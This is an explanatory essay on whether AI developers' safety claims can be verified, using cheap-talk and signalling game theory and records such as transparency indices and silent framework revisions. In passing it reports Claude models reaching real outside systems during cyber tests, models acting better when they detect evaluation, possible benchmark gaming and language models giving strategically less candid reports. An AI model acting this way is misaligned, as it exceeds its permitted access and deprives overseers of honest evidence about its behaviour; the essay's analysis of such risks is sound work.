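# Safety claims by AI developers: verification, mandatory disclosure and penalties for false statements

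## What are safety claims, and why can outsiders often not check them?

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer about how dangerous one of its models is, or about what the developer does to prevent it from causing harm. Developers make these claims in system cards (technical documents published with a new model), periodic risk reports, written safety policies and interviews. Most of what regulators, customers and the public know about the risks comes from the AI companies, as ETV Bharat noted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves on safety.

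Economists have long studied markets where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. The seller of a bad used car, for example, calls it good, just as the seller of a good one does. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes the same problem in markets for AI systems, where suppliers can advertise favourable benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and under-report limitations and safety risks. A developer with a serious hidden problem gains by sounding like a developer without one. How far an outsider should believe a safety claim depends partly on whether anybody could catch a false one, and that varies a good deal with what the developer has claimed.

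### Four kinds of claim

Some claims report a test result. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, grades each new model against capability thresholds called High and Critical. In November 2026 it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not, according to passages quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The reassuring claim, that Sol did not meet the threshold, would be shown false if Sol met it in a rerun of the same tests. But such a claim covers only the test result, while listeners usually want to know about the model itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. It also warned that results can change with small design choices, such as whether questions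 are multiple-choice, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Developers also claim that a safeguard exists, covers certain uses and works. A single logged counterexample refutes a claim of full coverage. Since May 2025, Anthropic has deployed models with classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors, a gap of eleven months and 133 million chats. Anthropic later disclosed the gap, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who took "our models carry bioweapon classifiers" to mean that all traffic was screened was wrong during that period, and only someone with the logs could have found out.

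Outsiders cannot check a promise about future conduct when a developer makes it. They can only check later whether the developer kept it, which is hard if the developer is free to change the wording. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out which precautions the company intends to take as its models grow more capable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the third version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Mowshowitz also complained that the change from the previous version broke promises on which people had relied, but still expected the policy to have some influence on what the company does.

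The broadest safety claims are judgments about overall risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned models (models acting against their developer's intentions) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

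Almost no single event could show a verdict like that to be false, because a catastrophe can occur when the prior risk was low and a year can pass without one when the risk was high. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example in which risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can measure that risk by counting accidents, since a system exactly at that threshold would produce one such event every ten million years on average.

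A risk verdict is therefore only as sound as the argument behind it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write such arguments down as safety cases. A safety case has an objective (what counts as safe enough), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions in which all this holds). The reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues note criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

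Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its misalignment verdict into eight numbered claims. The third, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", has four lines of support, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Critics can challenge each piece separately, which is an improvement over a bare verdict. The four weaker judgements together support the stronger one if they rest on separate evidence, but they support it much less if they share a blind spot, such as failing to detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

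### What makes a claim verifiable

In AI governance, the idea that developers should make checkable claims goes back to an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco and the report that came out of it, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The report started from the complaint that many companies had adopted ethics principles, but the principles were not binding and outsiders could not tell whether a company was living up to its own. It argued that people trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround aircraft manufacturers, rather than the manufacturers' publicity about safety.

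Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. Such a claim must be precise enough to be shown false, but the evidence need not settle it with certainty. This differs from formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof to establish that software has some property. Their examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor could compare with records, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which hardly any record could contradict. They judged that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the limited information that developers made public, and conceded that some important claims can never be verified.

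A safety claim is verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and someone other than the developer can check it. Regulators and customers cannot use evidence that exists only on the developer's servers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that companies still do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. This seems slightly too harsh about structure, given Anthropic's numbered claims, but right about the rest. Outsiders cannot refute a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" without knowing what probability the phrase stands for.

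### Why checking fails

An outsider may be unable to check even a precise claim for any of three reasons, which need different remedies.

The most obvious reason outsiders often cannot check safety claims is lack of access. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. The public can read the main conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would add to the risk METR was worried about.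 This defence is reasonable, but readers still cannot tell whether a given cut protects the public or the company, and have to rely on METR's descriptions of what is missing.

A defensible claim can leave a different impression when evidence is left out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the fuller version that METR read in private gave a matching central estimate of just below two, but it also said that a figure above two seemed plausible, a doubt that the public sentence left out.

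More access does not help outsiders check a claim that no test settles. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but even with this material they could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to say whether training simply taught the model to game them.

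Two developments are making safety claims harder to check. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may then behave better than they would in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that this makes testing before release harder, as Transformer reported in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the report's chair. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Some tests have also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, noted that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score so near the top that the tests no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one.

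Finally, the developer may not know whether a claim is true. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe. A statement in early August that there had been three incidents would have been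 sincere but false. Similarly, the company had not noticed the gap in the bioweapon classifiers earlier.

A developer can also make a correct safety claim without good evidence for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. The report relied on a small staff survey in which one missing answer was counted as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

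Outsiders need access in the first case and better science in the second. In the third, the developer needs to examine its own systems more closely. The third case also shows that a false claim is not always a lie, because the developer may believe it, but readers cannot tell an honest error from a lie by the wording alone.

### A game with private information

Game theory offers a way to work out what a claim is worth when the listener cannot check it. The simplest useful model has two players, a developer who makes a claim and a receiver who acts on it, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow a release or a customer deciding whether to buy.

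The developer has a *type*, a fact about itself that it knows and the receiver does not. A sound developer's model has no serious hidden risk, while a hidden-risk developer's model has a serious risk that outsiders cannot see. This is a simplification, since real risk comes in degrees and a real developer may not know its own type.

Before hearing anything, the receiver has a *prior belief*: the share x of developers that are hidden-risk. The developer then sends a *message*, such as "our model is safe", and the receiver revises its belief by *Bayes' rule*. Let a be the probability that a hidden-risk developer sends the message, and b the probability that a sound developer sends it. The chance r that a developer who sent it is hidden-risk is

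r = xa / (xa + (1 − x)b).

Counting developers gives the same answer. Suppose that 30 developers in 100 are hidden-risk, that all 70 sound developers claim to be safe, and that half of the hidden-risk ones do too. The receiver hears 85 claims, of which 15 are false, so r is 15/85, or about 18%. This is lower than the receiver's initial 30% only because some hidden-risk developers did not claim to be safe.

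The receiver then makes its *decision*, choosing whatever is best for it given r. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no type of developer would gain by switching messages and the receiver would not gain by deciding differently, given beliefs that follow from what developers actually do. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it and still last, because nobody gains by changing course alone. If every developer claims to be safe, nobody is ever silent, and the formula gives zero divided by zero for silence. The analyst then has to assume what a receiver would infer from silence.

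There are three kinds of equilibrium. In a *pooling* equilibrium, both types send the same message, so a = b and the receiver keeps its prior belief. In a *separating* equilibrium, the types send different messages and the receiver learns which type it is facing. In a *semi-pooling* equilibrium, the hidden-risk developer lies only some of the time, as in the count above. It will do this only if it does equally well whether or not it lies.

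### The running example

Let 30% of developers be hidden-risk, so that x = 0.3. The figure is chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody knows the true share. Release is worth B = 100 to any developer, sound or not, so both types want approval equally. The receiver gains 1 if it approves a sound model, loses 4 if it approves a hidden-risk one, and gets 0 if it refuses. (The developer's 100 and the receiver's 1 and 4 are on separate scales, and nothing depends on comparing them.)

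If the receiver believes that the chance of hidden risk is r, approval brings it on average

(1 − r) × 1 − r × 4 = 1 − 5r.

Refusing a model yields 0, so approval is worthwhile only if 1 − 5r is at least 0, which means r can be at most 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. At r = 0.2, there are four sound models for every hidden-risk one, so the four gains of 1 equal the single loss of 4.

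## Does a safety claim tell anyone anything if it costs nothing to make?

In the running example, 30 developers in 100 are hidden-risk, and the receiver approves a model only if it puts the chance of hidden risk at 0.2 or below. Suppose the receiver believes every developer that calls its model safe. The 70 sound developers call their models safe because approval is worth 100 to them. The 30 hidden-risk developers make the same claim, because they also get 100 if they make it and nothing if they admit the problem. The receiver therefore hears 100 identical claims, 30 of them false. In Bayes' rule a and b both equal 1, so r is 0.3, the same as before any developer made a claim. At that belief, approval brings the receiver 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 per model, so it refuses all 100 developers, including the 70 sound ones.

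The claims would be useful to the receiver if enough hidden-risk developers chose not to make them. If only 17 of the 30 lied, the receiver would hear 87 claims, 17 of them false, so r would be just under 0.2 and the receiver would gain by approving. But each of the other 13 could gain 100 by making the claim too, and there is no penalty to deter them. Stronger wording does not help the sound developers either, since a hidden-risk developer can write "rigorously tested" as easily as "safe".

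Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send, nobody can check it, and the sender faces no penalty if it is false. In a *babbling equilibrium*, the receiver ignores such messages. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that this outcome lasts because a sender who is ignored may as well make random noises, which the receiver is right to ignore. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and some also have informative ones. But *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024) points out that every equilibrium is uninformative if the sender wants the same yes-or-no decision whatever the truth is. The developers in the running example are in that position. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) similarly concludes that AI companies' ethics statements cannot show good intent unless they reliably accompany good behaviour.

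Now suppose only 10 developers in 100 are hidden-risk, so that x = 0.1. All 100 still claim to be safe and the receiver still learns nothing, but it approves everyone because its starting belief is already below 0.2. It gains 90 from the sound models and loses 40 on the others, which leaves 50. Ten dangerous models reach the market, and the false claims about them go unnoticed because the receiver would have approved the same models if no developer had made a claim. So regulators or customers who go along with developers' reassurances may have learned nothing from them, and may simply have thought from the start that most models were fine.

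### What honest developers lose

When x is 0.3, the hidden-risk developers deceive nobody. The receiver's loss comes from turning away the 70 sound models, each of which would have brought it a gain of 1. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, counted this kind of loss as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what dishonest sellers take from their buyers.

Akerlof's example is a market for used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average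 car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

Car owners in this example can't change the quality of their cars. A developer has some control over whether its model carries a hidden risk, because it can spend more on finding and fixing problems. This control arguably makes matters worse. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group instead of the seller who provided it. At x = 0.1, a developer that spends heavily on safety gets the same approval as one that does not. If enough developers notice this and cut their safety spending, x rises above 0.2 and the receiver starts refusing everyone, even if the market had run smoothly on empty claims for some time.

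### When interests partly overlap

This argument depends on both kinds of developer wanting approval equally. Cheap talk costs the speaker nothing, but the listener's response still affects the speaker, who has a reason to tell the truth if a mistaken response would hurt them both. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company must put a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will describe her ability honestly and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the company can't rely on her word, and she would have to prove her ability in some way that costs her something.

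Most real cases lie between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows a number and a listener who acts on what the speaker says about it. They found that in equilibrium the speaker divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Communication is more informative when the speaker and listener want more similar things.

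To apply this to AI, put the safety of a model on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to give the developer as much freedom as the model's safety warrants, and the developer wants a bit more than that. Call the excess d. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest number of intervals that can survive (with b for the excess) as

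N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/d), rounded up.

There can be seven intervals at d = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At 0.25 and above, a single interval covers the whole scale, so the claim conveys no information.

With d = 0.12, the boundary between the two intervals is at 0.26. The receiver acts on the midpoint of whichever interval the developer reports, which is 0.13 for the lower and 0.63 for the upper. A developer whose true value is 0.20 would like the receiver to act on 0.32. The lower report leads the receiver to a value 0.19 too low, and the upper report to one 0.31 too high, so the developer truthfully reports the lower interval. If the receiver took exact numbers at face value, the same developer would report 0.32. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.12, the developer would add another 0.12, and the numbers would soon carry no information.

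This is a partial defence of ratings like "low" and "very low". Such ratings are imprecise, as critics reasonably complain, but a developer with a stake in the answer could not credibly give a precise figure without evidence. The defence works only if the developer would sometimes choose the worse rating. In the running example it never would, because the decision is all or nothing and each developer wants a yes.

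Comparisons are an exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell only one of them and does not care which. The seller can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer might be believable when it says which of its two models is more dangerous, even if nobody should believe what it says about how dangerous either one is. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, which seems important here because a developer that earns more from one model would have a reason to call that one safer.

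### How far do developers' interests overlap with the public's?

Developers have commercial reasons to want safe models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which businesses build products on a developer's AI model and bear costs related to safety. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the developer profits from investing in safety, and competition among the businesses generally leads to more investment. But a developer can also charge more for safety that its customers merely believe in, so it has a commercial reason to tell the truth only if customers eventually find out whether its claims were true.

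Developers have less reason to back their safety claims with evidence when customers have little ability to check them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that when users can choose among many similar systems, developers can gain more use by seeming trustworthy and flattering users than by supplying evidence that makes checking easy. The worst accidents would also mostly hurt third parties, so neither developers nor their customers have a full incentive to prevent them.

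A developer's own rules can also make its interests diverge from the public's. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds before the required safeguards were in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think it had actually made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, lists this incentive among the reasons for the change.

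Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the automatic consequence, arguing that it is easier to be honest in a risk report when a bad conclusion does not force the company to stop. He is right in Crawford and Sobel's terms, because if admitting a risk harms the developer less, d shrinks and its reports can carry more information. But people outside the company want the information so that they can act on it. If a regulator began to block releases whenever a developer reported a high risk, the developer would again have a reason to understate risks, whatever its own policy said.

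### Can reputation keep developers honest?

The running example has a single claim and a single decision, while real developers release one model after another to the same regulators and customers. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel studied repeated dealings in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's motives. The speaker benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and this can support long relationships without a binding contract. Sobel also described when the speaker benefits from using that reputation to mislead the listener.

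Extending the running example shows both. Suppose that each new model has a 30% chance of carrying a hidden risk, whatever the developer's earlier models were like, and that the receiver believes a developer until catching it in a lie, and never again. An honest developer wins approval for 70% of its models, which is worth 70 per release on average. If it values each release at 0.9 times the one before, its future is worth 70 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 630. A developer whose model has a hidden risk can gain 100 today by lying. If the receiver is certain to catch the lie at once, the developer loses 630 by lying, so it tells the truth.

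This result is easy to reverse. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is 63 and the developer gains by lying; the break-even chance is about 16%. If exposure is certain but comes only after 20 more releases (five years at one release a quarter), the present value of the loss is about 77 and the developer again gains by lying. And if releasing one model is worth 1,000, the developer will lie about it even though everyone will find out immediately.

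All three conditions seem plausible for advanced AI. Exposure can be unlikely because a verdict of "low risk" is hard to prove wrong. It can be late because a hidden flaw may do no visible damage for years, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its own bioweapon classifiers. The most capable models are also likely to be the most valuable to release, and they are the ones about which the public most needs the truth. Reputation probably works best for modest claims about ordinary products, which many customers test every day.

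A safety claim does have some force inside the company that makes it. Karnofsky reports that after Anthropic published a detailed account of its safeguards, people discussing possible changes to them often pointed out that the company would have to explain any change in its next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk. He has a stake in the matter, but the mechanism is believable. It depends on the company having published something specific enough that departing from it would be embarrassing.

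### Do people lie as often as the theory predicts?

Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory suggests. In the best-known laboratory test of this, Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), only the sender knew what two options would pay. The sender told the receiver which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose for both. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. The share fell to 17% when the receiver's loss rose to $10, and was 52% when the gain and the loss were both $10. About four receivers in five followed the advice.

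A purely selfish sender who expected the receiver to follow the advice would have lied every time. *The Aversion to Lying* (2009) reports experiments in which people disliked lying about private information, and disliked it more when the lie was bigger or when they had made a stronger promise. They lied least when they could write messages in their own words. Hasani Balyani and colleagues similarly summarise the experiments on Crawford and Sobel's game as showing that human senders reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but often reveal more than its most informative equilibrium allows.

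Hasani Balyani and colleagues then gave the sender's role to eight language models and collected 39,569 messages. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation, the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 when their interests differed from the receiver's, while the theory allows between 0.18 and 0.53. The averages exclude one model that often failed to follow the required format. The models typically stated the true number plus their own bias, which a receiver can easily subtract. But when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, some of the reasoning models used the strategic intervals in most of their messages. So if a developer let a model draft its safety claims, neither the developer nor anyone else could count on the model to stay candid regardless of its instructions.

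There are good reasons to doubt that the human results apply to companies. Gneezy's senders lied three times as often when the gain rose from $1 to $10 with the harm unchanged, and the gain from releasing a leading AI model is vastly larger. Gneezy also found that people lied less when the harm to the listener was large and certain, whereas the harm from a hidden risk is uncertain and falls on strangers. In a company, several people also work on a claim together. One may run the tests, another may choose which results to publish, and a third may write the summary, so the claim can mislead without any of them telling a lie they would be ashamed of.

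Still, the simple model is too pessimistic. In it, developers with hidden risks never volunteer bad news, but Anthropic disclosed both the classifier gap and the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. People in a company may dislike lying, and they can quit or talk to journalists. If they object more to large lies than to small ones, we should expect developers to mislead mainly through omissions and vague wording rather than outright falsehoods.

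### The record of AI developers

The public record broadly fits that expectation, starting with what companies leave out. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. They asked companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. This fall overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 index used tougher indicators and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy its training used in the 2024 index but not in the 2025 one.

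Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish safety test results but say too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which looks a lot like pooling. Wan and colleagues think these companies all want to avoid a low ranking but have no incentive to earn a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest, as one would expect if business customers pay for safety and ask more questions. A low score is not evidence of a hidden risk, though, since many indicators concern matters like energy use and the treatment of data workers.

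Developers can also change a promise without saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined twelve developers' safety frameworks (policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy), using all 43 public versions Zhu could find. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Such an account existed for eight of the pairs, and those pairs contained 392 material changes.

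For 64% of the material changes, readers of those accounts could not have learned both which commitment had changed and in which direction. The accounts mentioned the general kind of commitment involved in about half of these changes, but gave no hint of the rest, which make up 30% of all material changes.

| Changes to safety frameworks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments changed, all twelve pairs | 306 | |
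| of which weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 230 | 75% |
| Weakenings that the developer's account did not identify | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings that the developer's account did not identify | 28 of 54 | 52% |

The direction of the unidentified changes matters more than the overall rate. Developers failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings, both overall and in seven of the eight pairs. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0 of its policy, for example, it explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments but gave no hint of 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

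These figures should be read with some caution. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, and no other human coded them independently. The checks agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the rate from 64% to 49%. Zhu does not infer intent to conceal. An innocent explanation for part of the pattern is that people who write changelogs describe what they set out to do and overlook smaller losses. This would not explain why they overlook losses more often than gains.

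Vague wording also protects a developer, because nobody can show that it is false. Google DeepMind's framework once defined a threshold for automated research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, which a reader could have checked against data, at least roughly. Zhu found that the next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as sharpened. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards and found that many were too vague to establish what a company had to do. Scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, and nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

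Vague wording can also help a developer defend itself when it is accused of breaking a commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Brittney Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. She says the company conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. The critics Gallagher cites did not find the wording ambiguous, but no independent body could decide who was right.

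A broken promise is easier to identify if the promise contained a number. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. For someone who had relied on that commitment, it makes little practical difference whether Anthropic broke it or revised it. Mowshowitz asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people who acted on the original promise. Karnofsky replies that the policy had always allowed for revision, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

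Clear falsehoods are rarer in this record. The closest case in Gallagher's account is Google's February 2026 update to the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations covered it. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated mode had been running on a new model. If so, the statement was false, though the spokesperson may have believed it. Only Google could say for certain which model had been running, and only the developer can check most claims that are precise enough to be false. The small number of known falsehoods is therefore weak evidence that developers are candid.

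## Can a safe developer prove itself without being forced to?

If nobody believes a sound developer's claims, it can still take an action that a hidden-risk developer could not profitably copy, or it can provide evidence. In the running example, it has good reason to try because the receiver refuses all 100 developers and approval is worth 100 to each.

### Signals that cost more to fake

An expensive action does not by itself prove that a developer is safe. Suppose the receiver approves any developer that spends 60 on a safety gesture. Safe and hidden-risk developers will both spend it, since approval is worth 100 to each. The receiver then faces the same 30% share of hidden-risk developers as before, so it goes back to refusing everyone, and no developer makes the gesture.

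The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 what a signal needs, using education as the example. Suppose employers cannot see how productive applicants are, and that studying teaches them nothing useful but is harder for the less productive ones. A degree can still earn its holder more pay, because some amount of study is worthwhile for productive people and too much trouble for the rest. Spence's condition for AI developers is that the signal must cost a hidden-risk developer more than it costs a sound one. If the receiver approves only developers that send the signal, the two types separate when

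cost to a sound developer < 100 < cost to a hidden-risk developer.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to any developer, and each week of delay before release costs a sound developer 2 and a hidden-risk developer 5. A 20-week delay would cost the hidden-risk developer the full 100, so it would not seek approval, while the sound developer would lose 40 and keep 60. If a week cost the hidden-risk developer only 2.5, the delay would have to last 40 weeks, and the sound developer would keep just 20. If a week cost both of them 2, no delay would work, because both would accept the same delays.

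A signal can work and still be wasteful. When 30% of developers are hidden-risk, the waste is worthwhile because sound developers would get nothing without a signal. When only 10% are hidden-risk, the receiver would approve everyone without one. If it insists on a 20-week delay in that case, its own gain rises from 50 to 90, but every sound developer ends up 40 worse off than if nobody had to prove anything.

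### Delaying a release

A hidden-risk developer probably doesn't lose more from a week of delay than a safe one. A developer that waits loses sales and falls behind its rivals, and both losses depend on its position in the market rather than on flaws in its model. The hidden-risk developer may even lose less, because it can use the time to fix the problem. Outsiders who realise this might take a delay as a bad sign. A delay does help if something that happens during it, such as testing by outsiders, would probably expose a hidden risk, but then the evidence comes from the testing.

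A developer can also withhold a model from the public and keep using it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than its public Astra model, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that try to pace their development together but can observe each other's progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks the arrangement build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking it more attractive. The paper's model assumes that new capabilities earn nothing until the firm deploys them. A developer that uses an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research gives up less by holding it back than this assumption implies.

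Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that same week that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. If Bessent is right, a long delay is an enormous sacrifice. But it is a sacrifice for sound and hidden-risk developers alike, so a receiver cannot tell from it which kind it is dealing with.

### Letting outsiders in

Access for outside testers comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a hidden-risk developer has something for them to find. Suppose that any developer giving access loses 10 in staff time and leaked secrets, and that testers catch half of all hidden risks and never raise a false alarm. A hidden-risk developer still has an even chance of winning 100, so it accepts the loss of 10. All 100 developers let the testers in, and 85 pass. Of those 85, 15 are hidden-risk, which is just under 18%. This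 is below the receiver's limit of 20%, so the receiver approves all 85, gaining 70 from the safe developers and losing 60 on the hidden-risk ones, for a net gain of 10.

So access can be worth having even if every developer with hidden risks also offers it. Testers would have to catch 90% of hidden risks to deter those developers entirely, but only about 42% to make approval worthwhile for the receiver.

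A hidden-risk developer can copy this signal more effectively by controlling what the testers see. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, mentions that a lab could deceptively choose which model to show auditors. If this trick cut the share of hidden risks caught from 50% to 30%, then 21 of the 91 developers that passed (23%) would be hidden-risk, and the receiver would again have to refuse all of them, including the 70 sound ones.

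Brundage thinks the problem is difficult but probably solvable. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and the evidence that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. But inspectors routinely check that chemical factories are not making weapons, while protecting the owners' intellectual property. Writing before the 2024 US election, Brundage judged that no pre-release testing had yet come close to the required standard of proof. METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026 went considerably further, although much of its evidence stayed private.

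### Posting a bond

A developer could also deposit money as a bond, which it would forfeit if a serious hidden flaw came to light within, say, five years. Suppose a hidden-risk developer has a 25% chance of being found out. A bond of 400 then costs it 100 on average, which wipes out its gain from approval. If a sound developer has a 1% chance of losing the bond by mistake, the bond costs it only 4 on average, plus the interest it could have earned. In theory this is the best of the signals, because a developer that knows its model is risky expects to lose far more by posting the bond than one that knows its model is sound. Unlike a promise to pay, a deposit also remains available if the developer goes bankrupt.

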